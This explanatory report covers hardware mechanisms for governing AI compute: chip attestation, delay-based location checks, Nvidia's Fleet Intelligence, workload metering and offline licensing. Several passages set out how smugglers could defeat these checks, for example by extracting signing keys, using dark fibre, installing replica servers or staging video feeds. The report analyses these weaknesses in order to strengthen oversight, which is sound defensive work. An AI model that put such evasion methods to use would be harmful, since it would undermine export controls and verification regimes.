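# Can AI safety mechanisms in hardware survive market pressure, or must they be built into commodity chips?

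## What are hardware safety mechanisms for AI, and what does building them into ordinary chips mean?

Hardware safety mechanisms for AI are features in or around AI chips that help an outsider determine what a chip is, where it is or what it is running, or that limit what the chip can do. Advocates want to use them for purposes ranging from catching chip smugglers to checking compliance with a future treaty on AI development. Some of the parts already ship in commercial products, but most of the governance uses are still proposals. It is an open question whether the mechanisms belong in special equipment for the customers who need it or in the ordinary chips that everyone buys.

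An AI accelerator is a chip designed for the large parallel calculations that AI requires. The best-known examples are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, which descend from video-game chips) and Google's TPUs (tensor processing units). Training a leading model takes a great many accelerators, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of more than 100,000 Nvidia H100s. Most accelerators are commodity chips, which means the maker sells the same product to many buyers for many uses. One buyer may use an H100 to train a language model and another may use one to run weather simulations, and the use can't be determined from the chip when it is sold.

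### Why hardware?

Chips are physical objects, unlike the other ingredients of an AI system, data and algorithms, which are easy to copy and send anywhere. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) names the properties that make computing power ("compute") practical to regulate. It is detectable because a large training run needs a site full of machines that draw a lot of electricity, excludable because a government can refuse a sale, and quantifiable because engineers can count the arithmetic operations that go into a model.

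Few firms make these chips, which also helps. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a supply chain in which the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) produce the high-bandwidth memory that accelerators depend on, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. A rule that binds a handful of companies could therefore reach nearly every new accelerator while affecting little else. High-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, according to an estimate that O'Gara and colleagues cite.

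Frontier AI chips can be counted, but the existing counts are incomplete. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation, which estimates that there are 20.2 million of these chips in the world and has traced 15.7 million to an owning company. Epoch attributes another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unidentified owners. Less is known about where the chips are. Epoch's catalogue of large data centres, which covers only sites that can be confirmed from public sources, accounts for 15% of them. These gaps are a good part of the case for building a mechanism into the chip itself. But millions of chips are already in use, and they will not contain a mechanism introduced in a later design.

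Such a feature is usually called a hardware-enabled mechanism, or HEM. O'Gara and colleagues define the term broadly, to include network cards and switches as well as accelerators. Their definition also covers solutions that work without new chips, through new firmware (the low-level software stored on a device that starts and controls it) that uses security functions the chip already has. So "building it in" can mean a redesign that takes years or an update to machines that are already running.

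Everyday products already contain many of these mechanisms. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), cites the iPhone, whose security hardware prevents users from installing unauthorised applications, and Google, which uses a similar approach to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. Many video games use a small security device in the player's computer to prevent cheating. Using such hardware on AI accelerators for the benefit of someone other than the owner or the manufacturer would be new.

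### What the mechanisms are for

The most immediate purpose is to enforce export controls. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, under controls run by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). According to CNAS, neither exporters nor officials can reliably tell who holds a chip once it has left the country. Exporters check buyers against a blacklist, but a smuggler can set up a shell company in days for a few thousand dollars, and investigators may need years to expose it. In one reported case, a smuggler created a company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China.

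A chip whose location could be verified remotely would make that trick harder. CNAS argues that it would also let officials write narrower rules, since they now apply licence requirements to whole countries partly because they cannot tell honest buyers from smugglers. O'Gara and colleagues, however, expect that a government would need extremely high confidence in the mechanism before rolling back any existing control. They think good location data would be more likely to keep controls from spreading to further countries.

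Another purpose is verifying compliance with rules or agreements about AI development. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on figures that developers report themselves, and that none has an independent technical means of checking them. Verification is harder between rival states, because neither wants to hold back without assurance that the other is doing the same, and neither wants foreign inspectors reading its code. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose that hardware could replace the neutral inspector that the two sides cannot find. A data centre could then prove that a model took less than an agreed amount of computation to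 train, without disclosing the exact amount or the method. This purpose is also the most technically demanding, and in Ansari's survey of 20 mechanisms, those that a treaty would need most are the least mature.

The remaining purpose is protecting AI models from theft. Training produces a large set of numbers, the model's weights, and a thief who copies them has the model. Nvidia's H100 already offers confidential computing, which runs work in a protected area of the processor that the machine's operator is not meant to be able to read or alter. Petrie and colleagues would go further and let weights leave a device only in encrypted form, possibly so that only particular other devices could decrypt them. CNAS cautions that the H100's protection does not hold against an attacker with physical access to the chip. Such an attacker could be a dishonest data centre employee or a foreign government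 with smuggled hardware.

The market problem arises because these purposes benefit different people. Buyers of accelerators pay for speed, memory and efficiency. A safety feature adds design work, outside scrutiny and perhaps some loss of performance, and buyers bear much of this burden through higher prices or inconvenience. Most of the benefit of foiling smugglers or verifying a treaty goes to others, and markets tend to undersupply such goods. Protecting models is a partial exception, because AI companies want their own weights kept safe, and Petrie and colleagues credit customer demand with bringing confidential computing to accelerators. At a workshop summarised in the National Academies' *Enabling a Resilient U.S. Microelectronics Ecosystem* (2024), Chris Irvine of the chip company Qualcomm said that demand from major customers, such as cloud providers, also largely drives his company's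 ordinary security work, and that in the commercial sector security often pays for itself through avoided liability. Chip companies have neither incentive to add a mechanism that no large customer requests and whose absence exposes nobody to a lawsuit.

### Where a mechanism could sit

Dedicated safety hardware is a separate device, or a special variant of a chip, made for a safety function and sold alongside ordinary chips. One such design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG) by Petrie and colleagues, puts the accelerator in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, smaller chip called the guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through the guarantee processor, which can sign statements about the work and, if its owner or a regulator has configured it to, block work that breaks a rule. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a detection system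 erases the secret keys and could also blow microscopic fuses in the accelerator, permanently disabling it.

A manufacturer could sell such units only to buyers who want them or whose export licence requires them. This is the easiest option to start with because the rest of the market would be unaffected, but buyers who intend to break the rules will choose the ordinary chip if they can get one. Petrie and colleagues do not expect their design to remain optional. They sketch a path in which demand for model security and US export policy bring the components to market, best practice becomes a requirement, and international governance comes later.

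If every commodity chip has the feature, buyers cannot choose a chip without it. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposes a hardened security module on all high-performance data-centre AI chips. A chip would run only if the module confirmed that it had valid, current firmware and, where the rules require one, a current operating licence. If the few countries in the supply chain coordinated, customers could not buy a new chip of this class without the module.

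In this proposal, "every chip" means data-centre accelerators and excludes phones and most consumer graphics cards. The boundary is a little porous, since O'Gara and colleagues mention customers who bought gaming cards in bulk and wired them together for AI training, in breach of Nvidia's terms. A rule for new chips also wouldn't cover old ones. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that existing hardware would keep operating for years with limited guarantees or none, even if some partial features could be added later. Ansari repeats an estimate that full on-chip metering of computation would take leading firms 18 months to four years to develop and a further four years to spread widely enough, so a decision made today would take five and a half to eight years to have its intended effect.

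The mechanism could also sit in equipment around the chip, such as network cards and switches, power meters or tamper-proof cameras. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that measurements taken outside the chip might verify accelerators that have no security features, though they leave open whether such methods can cover every case. A data-centre operator can add this equipment to a building full of older machines, which changes to future chip designs wouldn't affect. But someone has to know about the building, and a power meter in a registered data centre can't measure chips that a smuggler has moved elsewhere.

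Proposals often combine these locations. For example, to check where a chip is, a trusted server at a known place can time how long the chip takes to send back an answer signed with its secret key. This requires both a signing function inside the chip and a server far away from it.

### Present, switched on, checked

Whether a safety mechanism can survive the market involves three separate questions: whether the feature is present in the silicon, whether it is switched on during normal use, and whether someone other than the chip's owner checks the result and acts on it. Chip designers decide whether the feature is present. The manufacturer's defaults and the operator's choices determine whether it is switched on. Checking requires a customer, regulator or treaty partner with the authority and staff to do it.

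The H100's performance counters provide part of what a hardware safety mechanism would need. According to Ansari, the chip already tracks floating-point operations, memory accesses, power use and traffic between chips, which is much of what a regulator would want to know about a training run. Engineers added the counters for debugging, and they have survived in the market's leading product without any mandate because they are useful to buyers. But nobody designed them to resist falsification by the chip's owner, and they serve no governance purpose until an outsider has a trustworthy way to read them.

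Nvidia's location software has recently moved from voluntary use towards required use. In December 2025 the company presented Fleet Intelligence, a tool with which customers can monitor their own chips across several data centres. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that Nvidia confirmed the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but did not say whether it would help against smuggling. At that point some customers could use the tool, but no officials received the results. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that mainly rent out AI accelerators) outside the United States to adopt the software, which can track the location of processors for US government audits. The requirement did not depend on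 a new chip, but it changed who had to run the software and who might examine the output.

Some advocates want to install safety mechanisms before governments decide to use them. The January 2024 CNAS report recommends mandating security features in the most powerful chips and adds that governments need not use them immediately. A government could then respond to a new danger with a software update instead of waiting years for new chips. This is a serious argument for putting mechanisms in commodity chips before anyone has agreed on the rules. But it also gives chip owners a reason to be wary, since they cannot know how a dormant control will be used later. O'Gara and colleagues concede that governments could use carelessly designed mechanisms for surveillance.

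A safety mechanism can be built into a chip and still be too weak. According to both CNAS papers, commercial security features generally do not withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the chip, which is the situation when chips are smuggled.

### From reports to legislation

The US government showed interest before most of the proposals existed. When BIS tightened its export controls in October 2023, it invited ideas for hardware that could limit the training of large AI models with dangerous capabilities, and said it might exempt such chips from some restrictions. CNAS published *Secure, Governable Chips* on 8 January 2024. Ten days later, the research organisation RAND published a report on the same question, which CNAS credits as the source of the term "hardware-enabled mechanism". ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the three-part flexHEG study,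 which came out in April 2025.

Congress took up the narrower matter of location. Senator Tom Cotton and a bipartisan group in the House introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and in July the White House's AI Action Plan called for the government to explore location verification, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad, but it would not oblige manufacturers to put one in every chip they sell. A House committee approved the bill 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). By 11 November 2026 it was in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls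 in defense bill* (2026). In early December, Eastland reports, the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to include it in the final package, which Congress had yet to pass.

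## How can a chip prove what it is, where it is and what it is running?

A chip can prove its identity through attestation, in which it signs a statement with a secret key stored inside it. Location checks time a chip's reply, and workload reports rely on its activity log. Both depend on attestation, because the reply or log is worthless unless it came from that chip, running unaltered firmware. Nvidia already sells accelerators that can attest, and researchers have built prototypes of the location check, but trustworthy reports on training runs are still mostly at the design stage.

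### Attestation

Attestation relies on digital signatures. A signer has two mathematically related keys, a private one that produces signatures and a public one that anyone can use to check them. Working out the private key from the public one would take an impractical amount of computation, so a valid signature shows that whoever made it had the private key.

At the factory, the manufacturer puts a unique private key in each chip, or has the chip generate one, and signs a certificate linking the matching public key to a genuine chip of a certain model. Nvidia's certificates lead back to a master key that the company controls, known as its root of trust.

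When the chip powers up, the first code it runs typically comes from memory that nobody can rewrite after manufacture. In a step called secure boot, this code checks the next piece of firmware for the manufacturer's signature and stops if the signature is missing or invalid. The chip also measures the firmware, which means putting it through a hash function that turns a file of any size into a short string of digits. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different string.

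The verifier, an outsider who wants proof, then sends the chip a random number never used before, called a challenge. The chip combines the number with its measurements, signs the bundle and sends it back. Without the random number, a smuggler could record one good reply and replay it for years. The verifier now checks that the certificate came from the manufacturer, the signature matches the certificate, the random number is the one it sent, and the measurements match approved firmware. Nvidia keeps the expected values in files called Reference Integrity Manifests. According to Nvidia's technical description of its monitoring service, the company generates these files when it builds the firmware.

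If everything matches, the verifier knows that a genuine chip of a particular model is running a particular version of its firmware. That version may still have a security hole. An attacker can also reinstall an old version that the manufacturer signed before anyone discovered its flaws, and secure boot will accept it. Chips need roll-back protection to block outdated versions. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the H100 and some other AI chips appear to have this protection, but it is probably too weak for verifying a treaty, so governments might need new chips.

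Support for attestation also differs by chip generation. Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H100, can attest when they run in confidential-computing mode. The newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips can attest through Nvidia's fleet-monitoring service. Hopper chips can join the service but can't attest through it. A government that relied on the service today would therefore get signed evidence from new chips but only ordinary monitoring data from many older ones.

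### What confidential computing adds

An accelerator's attestation covers its own firmware and settings. The program that trains a model starts on the server's main processor, which loads the data and sends work to the accelerator, so the attestation does not cover that program.

Confidential computing adds evidence of which software is running. The main processor creates a protected virtual machine, which is an isolated computer simulated in software, then encrypts its memory and measures the software loaded into it. The virtual machine requests the accelerator's attestation and, if it is valid, opens an encrypted connection to the accelerator. A remote customer can demand evidence from both processors before sending a decryption key for the data. The customer then knows which software will handle the data, and the data centre's operator should see only encrypted traffic.

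A regulator could use the same arrangement by approving a monitoring program, publishing its hash and accepting reports only from machines that attest to running it. The program could release one agreed number, such as the total amount of computation, while the developer's code and data stayed private.

Confidential computing protects a customer from a nosy or compromised operator, but a regulator may have to worry about the customer, the operator and the owner. All three may be the same company, with the physical access that CNAS warned about and years to use it.

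### Timing a reply

Attestation does not show where a chip is, since a chip in Singapore and a chip in Shenzhen would return equally valid signatures. In delay-based location verification, a trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the challenge and measures how long the signed reply takes to arrive. Because no signal can travel faster than light, that time sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server.

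Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, and they have to go out and come back. Each millisecond of round-trip time therefore allows at most 100 km of distance:

maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose a landmark server in Singapore receives a valid reply from a chip after 5 milliseconds. The chip is at most 500 km away. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds, even over a perfectly straight cable and with no time spent computing the signature. The 5-millisecond reply therefore rules out Hainan and the Chinese mainland, which is farther north.

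The 200 km figure assumes ordinary glass fibre. Radio links and hollow-core cables carry signals at close to the speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious verifier would draw the circle at 750 km. Hainan would still be far outside. The measured delay also includes the time the chip takes to sign. As long as the verifier does not subtract an allowance for this, the circle will be larger than necessary but never too small.

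A slow reply doesn't establish where a chip is. A delay of 40 milliseconds might come from a chip in Shenzhen, a chip down the road on a congested network, or a chip whose owner is deliberately delaying the reply. The method can show that a chip is near a landmark, but not that it is far from one. It is therefore useful for export controls only if the owner must obtain a fast reply from the place where the chip is supposed to be. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests a central registry that ties each chip to a location, and dense networks of landmarks near countries where the risk of diversion is high.

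Even a fast reply places the chip only within a region. The 500 km circle around Singapore includes Kuala Lumpur, part of Sumatra and the Malaysian state of Johor just across the strait, so it can't confirm that a chip licensed for export only to Singapore is there. More landmarks help because the chip must lie where all their circles overlap. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reported by Tech Times, that the accuracy is about 20 miles (32 km) at best, which is too coarse to distinguish two data centres in the same city. With a single landmark, even that accuracy would require a reply within about a third of a millisecond, which leaves hardly any time for the signature and the network equipment.

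Satellite positioning is accurate to a few metres, but GPS receivers work out their position from faint radio signals that a nearby transmitter can imitate. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), favours measuring signal delays, which is less precise but harder to fake. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another approach, in which neighbouring systems constantly check that they can still reach each other. This does not reveal where they are, but a thief would have to move all of them together to avoid raising an alarm.

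### How a smuggler could beat the stopwatch

A prompt reply to the landmark shows only that something holding the chip's secret key is nearby. A smuggler who extracts the key can put it in a cheap computer in Singapore, which will reply promptly while the chip works in China. Tee and Happel point out this weakness in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* and propose identifying chips by small physical differences in the hardware, which a smuggler can't extract as he can a key. Their proof of concept re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests. Before an inspector could rely on a fingerprint, it would have to remain recognisable across many thousands of nearly identical chips and resist imitation.

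An easier attack exploits a generous time limit. Avellar and Grunewald note that a smuggler could make a chip seem closer than it is by using dark fibre (unused cable that a customer can rent for private traffic) or another fast connection. The signal still can't travel faster than light, but it can avoid the detours and queues that slow ordinary internet traffic. If officials accepted any reply within 25 milliseconds because honest customers kept failing a stricter test, a chip in Hainan with an almost straight private line to Singapore could pass. A strict limit prevents this, but it requires landmarks close to the honest customers.

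The landmarks are also a target. An adversary who takes control of one can report whatever times he likes.

In *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, Hoefer (2025) argues that smugglers could route location pings through proxy networks or switch them off. The proxy argument is strong against systems that estimate location from an internet address. It is much weaker against systems that time a signed reply, because a proxy adds delay, unless the smuggler has also put a copy of the signing key in the proxy. If a smuggler switches the pings off, officials can treat a registered chip's silence as a reason to investigate.

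However, a chip may fail to respond for many innocent reasons, such as being broken, in storage or in a secure facility with no outside connection. It also can't respond while it is in a crate, so the method would not detect diversion between export and installation, as Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge. Officials would notice the loss only when the chip failed to report from its destination, and by then they might not know where it was.

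Hoefer's better argument is that a chip's location doesn't show who is using it. A chip in Singapore, he writes, could be running regional services for an American company, or it could belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. A timing check would produce the same result in both cases. Location checks are meant to detect smuggling, and a Chinese company that rents computing power abroad has not smuggled anything.

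Supporters of the method mostly concede that it can be beaten. The Foundation for American Innovation, in *The Chip Security Act*, accepts that checks in software or firmware are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, but says such hardware would probably need significant further research. It sees the cheaper checks as a deterrent, particularly for large data centres, where a smuggler would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips. This argument is reasonable if faking each chip takes separate work, as it probably does when the keys have to be physically extracted. A firmware flaw that lets someone read the keys through software would be worse, because faking each additional chip would then take almost no work.

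### What it would cost, and what else might work

The practical evidence is thin but encouraging. Avellar and Grunewald report a successful, though rudimentary, prototype on Nvidia's H100. Google already tracks the location of its own AI chips, according to press reports. This suggests that running such a system across a large fleet is manageable, but Google controls both the chips and the buildings, so its system doesn't have to withstand an operator who wants to deceive it.

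A basic version of location verification appears to need no new silicon. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that the chips already have the necessary communication hardware, so Nvidia would need only a firmware update to let them communicate with landmarks. Avellar and Grunewald include the method among those that could be in place within about a year, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates two to four years. The estimates may differ partly because a treaty between rivals demands more than a first line of defence against smugglers.

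IAPS estimated in 2024 that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Ansari repeats this figure and adds that the network would have several dozen landmark servers. Avellar and Grunewald give a higher, more recent estimate of under $1 million for the firmware plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. Over five years, that totals between $12.5 million and $63.5 million. This is still little money for a large chipmaker, but the older figure should no longer be used as the price of the whole system.

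The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026) expects the Chip Security Act to also create work for BIS equivalent to ten more full-time employees, at a cost of $12 million over 2026–2031. That covers writing regulations, processing licences, finding unlicensed exporters and reporting to Congress. The bill allows on-site audits and legal attestations as well as location trackers, so this is not an estimate for running a network of landmarks.

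Whether any of this is good value depends on the alternatives. Avellar and Grunewald rate several by effectiveness and how much access they require, based on their own judgement rather than measured detection rates.

| Check | Effectiveness | Access required | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Low | Not invasive | Forged papers, hidden ownership |
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive | Labour and cost |
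| Remote video inspection | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only | Staged or AI-generated footage |
| Random return of chips | High | Relatively invasive | Needs a registry and trained staff abroad |
| Delay-based check | High | Not invasive | Blind until the chip is installed and online |

Smugglers can prepare for physical inspections. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the scheme involved replacing the missing equipment with non-working replica servers that carried manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, and one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald suggest reading serial numbers first and then confirming the result with an attestation from a powered-on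 chip, which a replica can't provide because it can't sign a challenge.

Video inspections are cheaper than site visits and require no travel. The International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors nuclear material with cameras in tamper-indicating containers. A new concern for data centres is that an operator could replace the live feed with a synthetic one. An auditor can make this harder by asking staff to do something unexpected, such as open a certain rack or hold up a code, but the video shows only labels and casings, so the auditor still can't tell what is inside.

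In a random return, BIS would pick serial numbers from a registry and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or similar office. Someone whose chips are in China would struggle to meet the deadline. The interruption to honest operators should be small, since they already replace failed chips. A study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips at an American supercomputing centre found a replacement rate of about 0.45% a year. Unlike the stopwatch, this check would also work for chips that never go online.

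In a cost-benefit analysis, CSET found the delay-based method more cost-effective than physical inspection and concluded that the best system would probably combine it with a small number of inspections. Avellar and Grunewald take much the same view, suggesting that continuous automatic checks would pick out suspicious sites and inspectors would then spend their limited time there.

### How Fleet Intelligence works

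Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is the nearest thing to a deployed version of these ideas, but Nvidia designed it as a monitoring service for data-centre operators. The operator installs a small open-source program, the agent, on each server. It reads the machine's condition without changing its configuration and sends the data to Nvidia's cloud service. Operators see their chips on a dashboard and get warnings about overheating, faults and idle capacity. According to Nvidia's notes for the agent (2026), it monitors power, temperature, clock speed, utilisation, memory, network use, drivers and software containers, among other things.

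The same agent has a separate attestation function. It collects firmware measurements signed by the chip and sends them to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, which compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or fail. The service repeats the check daily or whenever the operator asks.

An auditor should treat these two streams of data differently. A dishonest operator with full control of the server might alter a temperature reading on its way to Nvidia, but could not forge a signed measurement without the chip's key. Nvidia's technical description mentions signatures only for the integrity measurements, but CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), a Vietnamese report that draws on The Register, says the agent signs the whole package, including power use and network delay.

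It is less clear how the service establishes location. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* quotes an Nvidia official describing a method that estimates a chip's position from communication delays with Nvidia-run servers. The company's later technical description does not include this check. It describes grouping servers into "compute zones" by the physical or cloud location where they are enrolled, which seems to depend on what the operator enters. After Nvidia made the tool compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States, TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) noted that the company had not specified how audits would verify location.

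The value of an audit depends on these details. If the location comes from the enrolment form, the auditor has proof of the chip's identity but only the operator's word for where it is. If the location comes from delay measurements and Nvidia's server times the response to a fresh signed challenge, the speed of light limits how far away the chip can be. But if software on the operator's machine measures and reports the delay, the auditor has to trust that machine.

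Coverage is limited too. Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, but Voltgrid News reports that no outside party has checked that number. It is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI estimates exist, though Epoch's total includes other companies' chips. When Nvidia first announced the optional service, it stressed that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. This is consistent with the design, in which the chip supplies signed evidence and separate software has to request it. If an operator removes the agent, the reports stop and the chip keeps working.

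### Monitoring what a chip is running

A government or treaty partner may want to know how much computation went into a model. Sometimes a reliable count of chips is enough. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second in a number format widely used for training. A thousand of them running at full speed for 30 days could do about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a quarter of the 10²⁵ threshold in the EU's AI Act. If a verifier can confirm that a site has only a thousand H100s, it can conclude without looking at any code that no training run there crossed the threshold that month. A less precise number format would about double the speed, but the total would still be below the threshold.

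This reasoning does not help with a large site. A hundred thousand H100s could reach 10²⁵ operations in about 28 hours at full speed, or they might spend the whole year answering customers' questions, so the verifier has to know what the chips did.

Performance counters like those already in the H100 could count a chip's operations. A protected part of the chip would read the count at intervals, attach the time and the chip's identity, and sign the record. The verifier would then add up the counts from all the chips in a run. Other counters could help classify the work by its traffic. Training typically makes large groups of chips exchange updates at regular intervals, while serving a model to users tends to produce more varied traffic. But a developer could disguise the work by adding dummy traffic or changing the schedule.

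O'Gara and colleagues discuss a related kind of evidence, the cluster's configuration. Chips that train one model together need fast connections to each other, so if hardware reliably reported how many accelerators it was connected to, a verifier could tell whether a large training run was possible. Such a report would reveal much less about the developer's methods than a log of the computation would.

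A developer could understate the number of operations used to train a model by splitting the training run into pieces and declaring each as a separate, smaller model. To prevent this, chips could record a hash of the model's weights at the start and end of every piece. If the final hash of one piece matches the initial hash of another, the two belong to the same run. The verifier could also rerun a short, randomly chosen stretch of training on trusted machines to check that it leads from the recorded starting weights to the recorded final weights. The comparison must allow for small differences because accelerators may add numbers in a different order each time, which can change the rounding. The developer would have to provide the code and data for that stretch, but confidential computing might allow the check to run without a human inspector seeing them.

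Workload monitoring also needs a reliable inventory of chips, since even a perfect log from every declared chip would miss a training run in an undeclared building.

A finished model's weights can occasionally indicate what kind of chip trained it, without any help from the chip. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* reports on work by UnemploymentLabs, an independent research group that examined models with public weights. Training begins from random-looking starting values. Common software generates them by dividing the work among the chip's processing units, so the pattern depends on the number of units. Nvidia's Hopper chips have 132 units and its Blackwell chips have 148 or 152, depending on the version. The researchers repeated the procedure with different unit counts and found that the patterns in several Chinese models, including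 DeepSeek V4, matched Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow to be exported to China.

The technique identifies only the type of chip and roughly how many were used. The researchers acknowledge that it does not reveal where the chips were or whether anyone broke the law, since a Chinese company could have rented them abroad. It works only on published weights, and a developer who knows about it could presumably generate the starting values another way.

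The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that, even under pessimistic assumptions, countries could verify many possible AI agreements without speculative advances in technology. Some could be verified with existing hardware, while others would need major investment in verification equipment. If that equipment has to be inside the chip, the wait could be similar to the five and a half to eight years already mentioned for full on-chip metering.

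*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that adding location verification would probably take less than a year once a secure processor like the one in the flexHEG design was in place. But location verification might then be pointless, because if a government could trust that nobody had tampered with the processor, it could check the chip's work directly and would have much less reason to care which country the chip was in.

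## How could a chip limit what it is used for?

The mechanisms described so far produce evidence about a chip but leave it running. A usage limit stops or slows the chip unless a condition is met, even if no official is watching. In the simplest version, the chip works only while it has a valid licence. Other proposals would restrict which chips can work together, slow down AI work in particular, or check every job against a set of rules.

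| Limit | What the hardware measures | What triggers the limit | Who can lift it | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing | Clock cycles | The allowance runs out | Holder of the licensing key | Paper design, with commercial parallels |
| Interconnect limit | Which chips exchange data, and how fast | Fast traffic with a chip outside an approved group | Whoever approves the groups | Proposal |
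| Dynamic throttling | Nothing by itself | A detector or a signed command | Left open | Simulation |
| Embedded off-switches | Operations in each security block | A block's allowance runs out | Holders of the licensing keys | Paper design |
| FlexHEG | Data and instructions entering and leaving the chip | A job breaks a rule | Whoever may change the rules | Prototype of one measurement |

### Offline licensing

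Under offline licensing, a regulator signs a small file, the licence, that gives one particular chip an allowance of use. The chip counts down the allowance as it works and stops at zero until its owner supplies another licence. The owner can carry the file to the machine by hand, so the chip never needs a network connection.

CNAS and RAND both proposed versions of this in January 2024. A few months later, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) set out a minimal version that a chipmaker could deliver as a firmware update. The licence contains the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance in clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work. Petrie chose cycles because every AI chip can already count them and they correspond closely to running time, which is easy to write rules about. Cycle counts don't distinguish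 a training run from a weather simulation, so the licence can only allow or forbid all work.

Here is one licence cycle, with invented numbers. A chip with the identity number 7301 runs at 1.5 billion cycles a second, and the regulator issues it licence number 12 for 4 × 10¹⁵ cycles. If the chip runs continuously, the licence lasts about 31 days:

4 × 10¹⁵ cycles ÷ 1.5 × 10⁹ cycles per second ≈ 2.7 million seconds ≈ 31 days

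1. **Allowance.** After starting up, the chip finds the licence in its memory. It checks that the licence is for chip 7301, that 12 is higher than the number of any licence it has already used, that the allowance is plausible, and that the signature matches the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware. It then makes a permanent record that it has used licence 12 and adds 4 × 10¹⁵ cycles to its meter.
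2. **Use.** After ten days the meter has fallen to about 2.7 × 10¹⁵. If the power fails now, the owner loses the remaining 21 days, because the meter in the minimal design does not survive a shutdown and the chip won't accept licence 12 again.
3. **Expiry.** If the power stays on, the meter reaches zero on day 31 and the chip halts. It looks for licence 13 in its memory, and if it doesn't find one, it displays an error message and does no further work.
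4. **Renewal.** The owner sends the regulator the chip's identity number, along with any details the regulator requires about its location and use, and receives licence 13. If an inspector has found that chip 7301 is missing from its data centre, the regulator does not issue the licence.

A smuggler who had stored licences 13 and 14 could keep running the chip for another two months. Petrie suggests that regulators could demand an attestation that a chip has used its old licences before they issue more. Shorter licences would also help, but the chip would need more of them and may have little room to record their use. The most secure record uses microscopic fuses that the chip can blow but not restore, and Petrie guesses that a chip might have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence used up one fuse, a chip with 60 spare fuses could run for five years on monthly licences but only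 about 14 months on weekly ones.

The design needs firmware signature checks, roll-back protection and some memory that an attacker can't easily rewrite. Nvidia's public description of the H100 suggests that it has all of these, so Petrie estimated that engineers could build a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six. But he had no access to Nvidia's internal designs, and his paper does not report a prototype. Owners would also have to install an update that restricts machines they have already bought. Petrie suggests requiring this by law or, failing that, making the update a condition of the warranty or of easier export approval for future purchases. Neither incentive would do much to persuade someone who already has smuggled chips.

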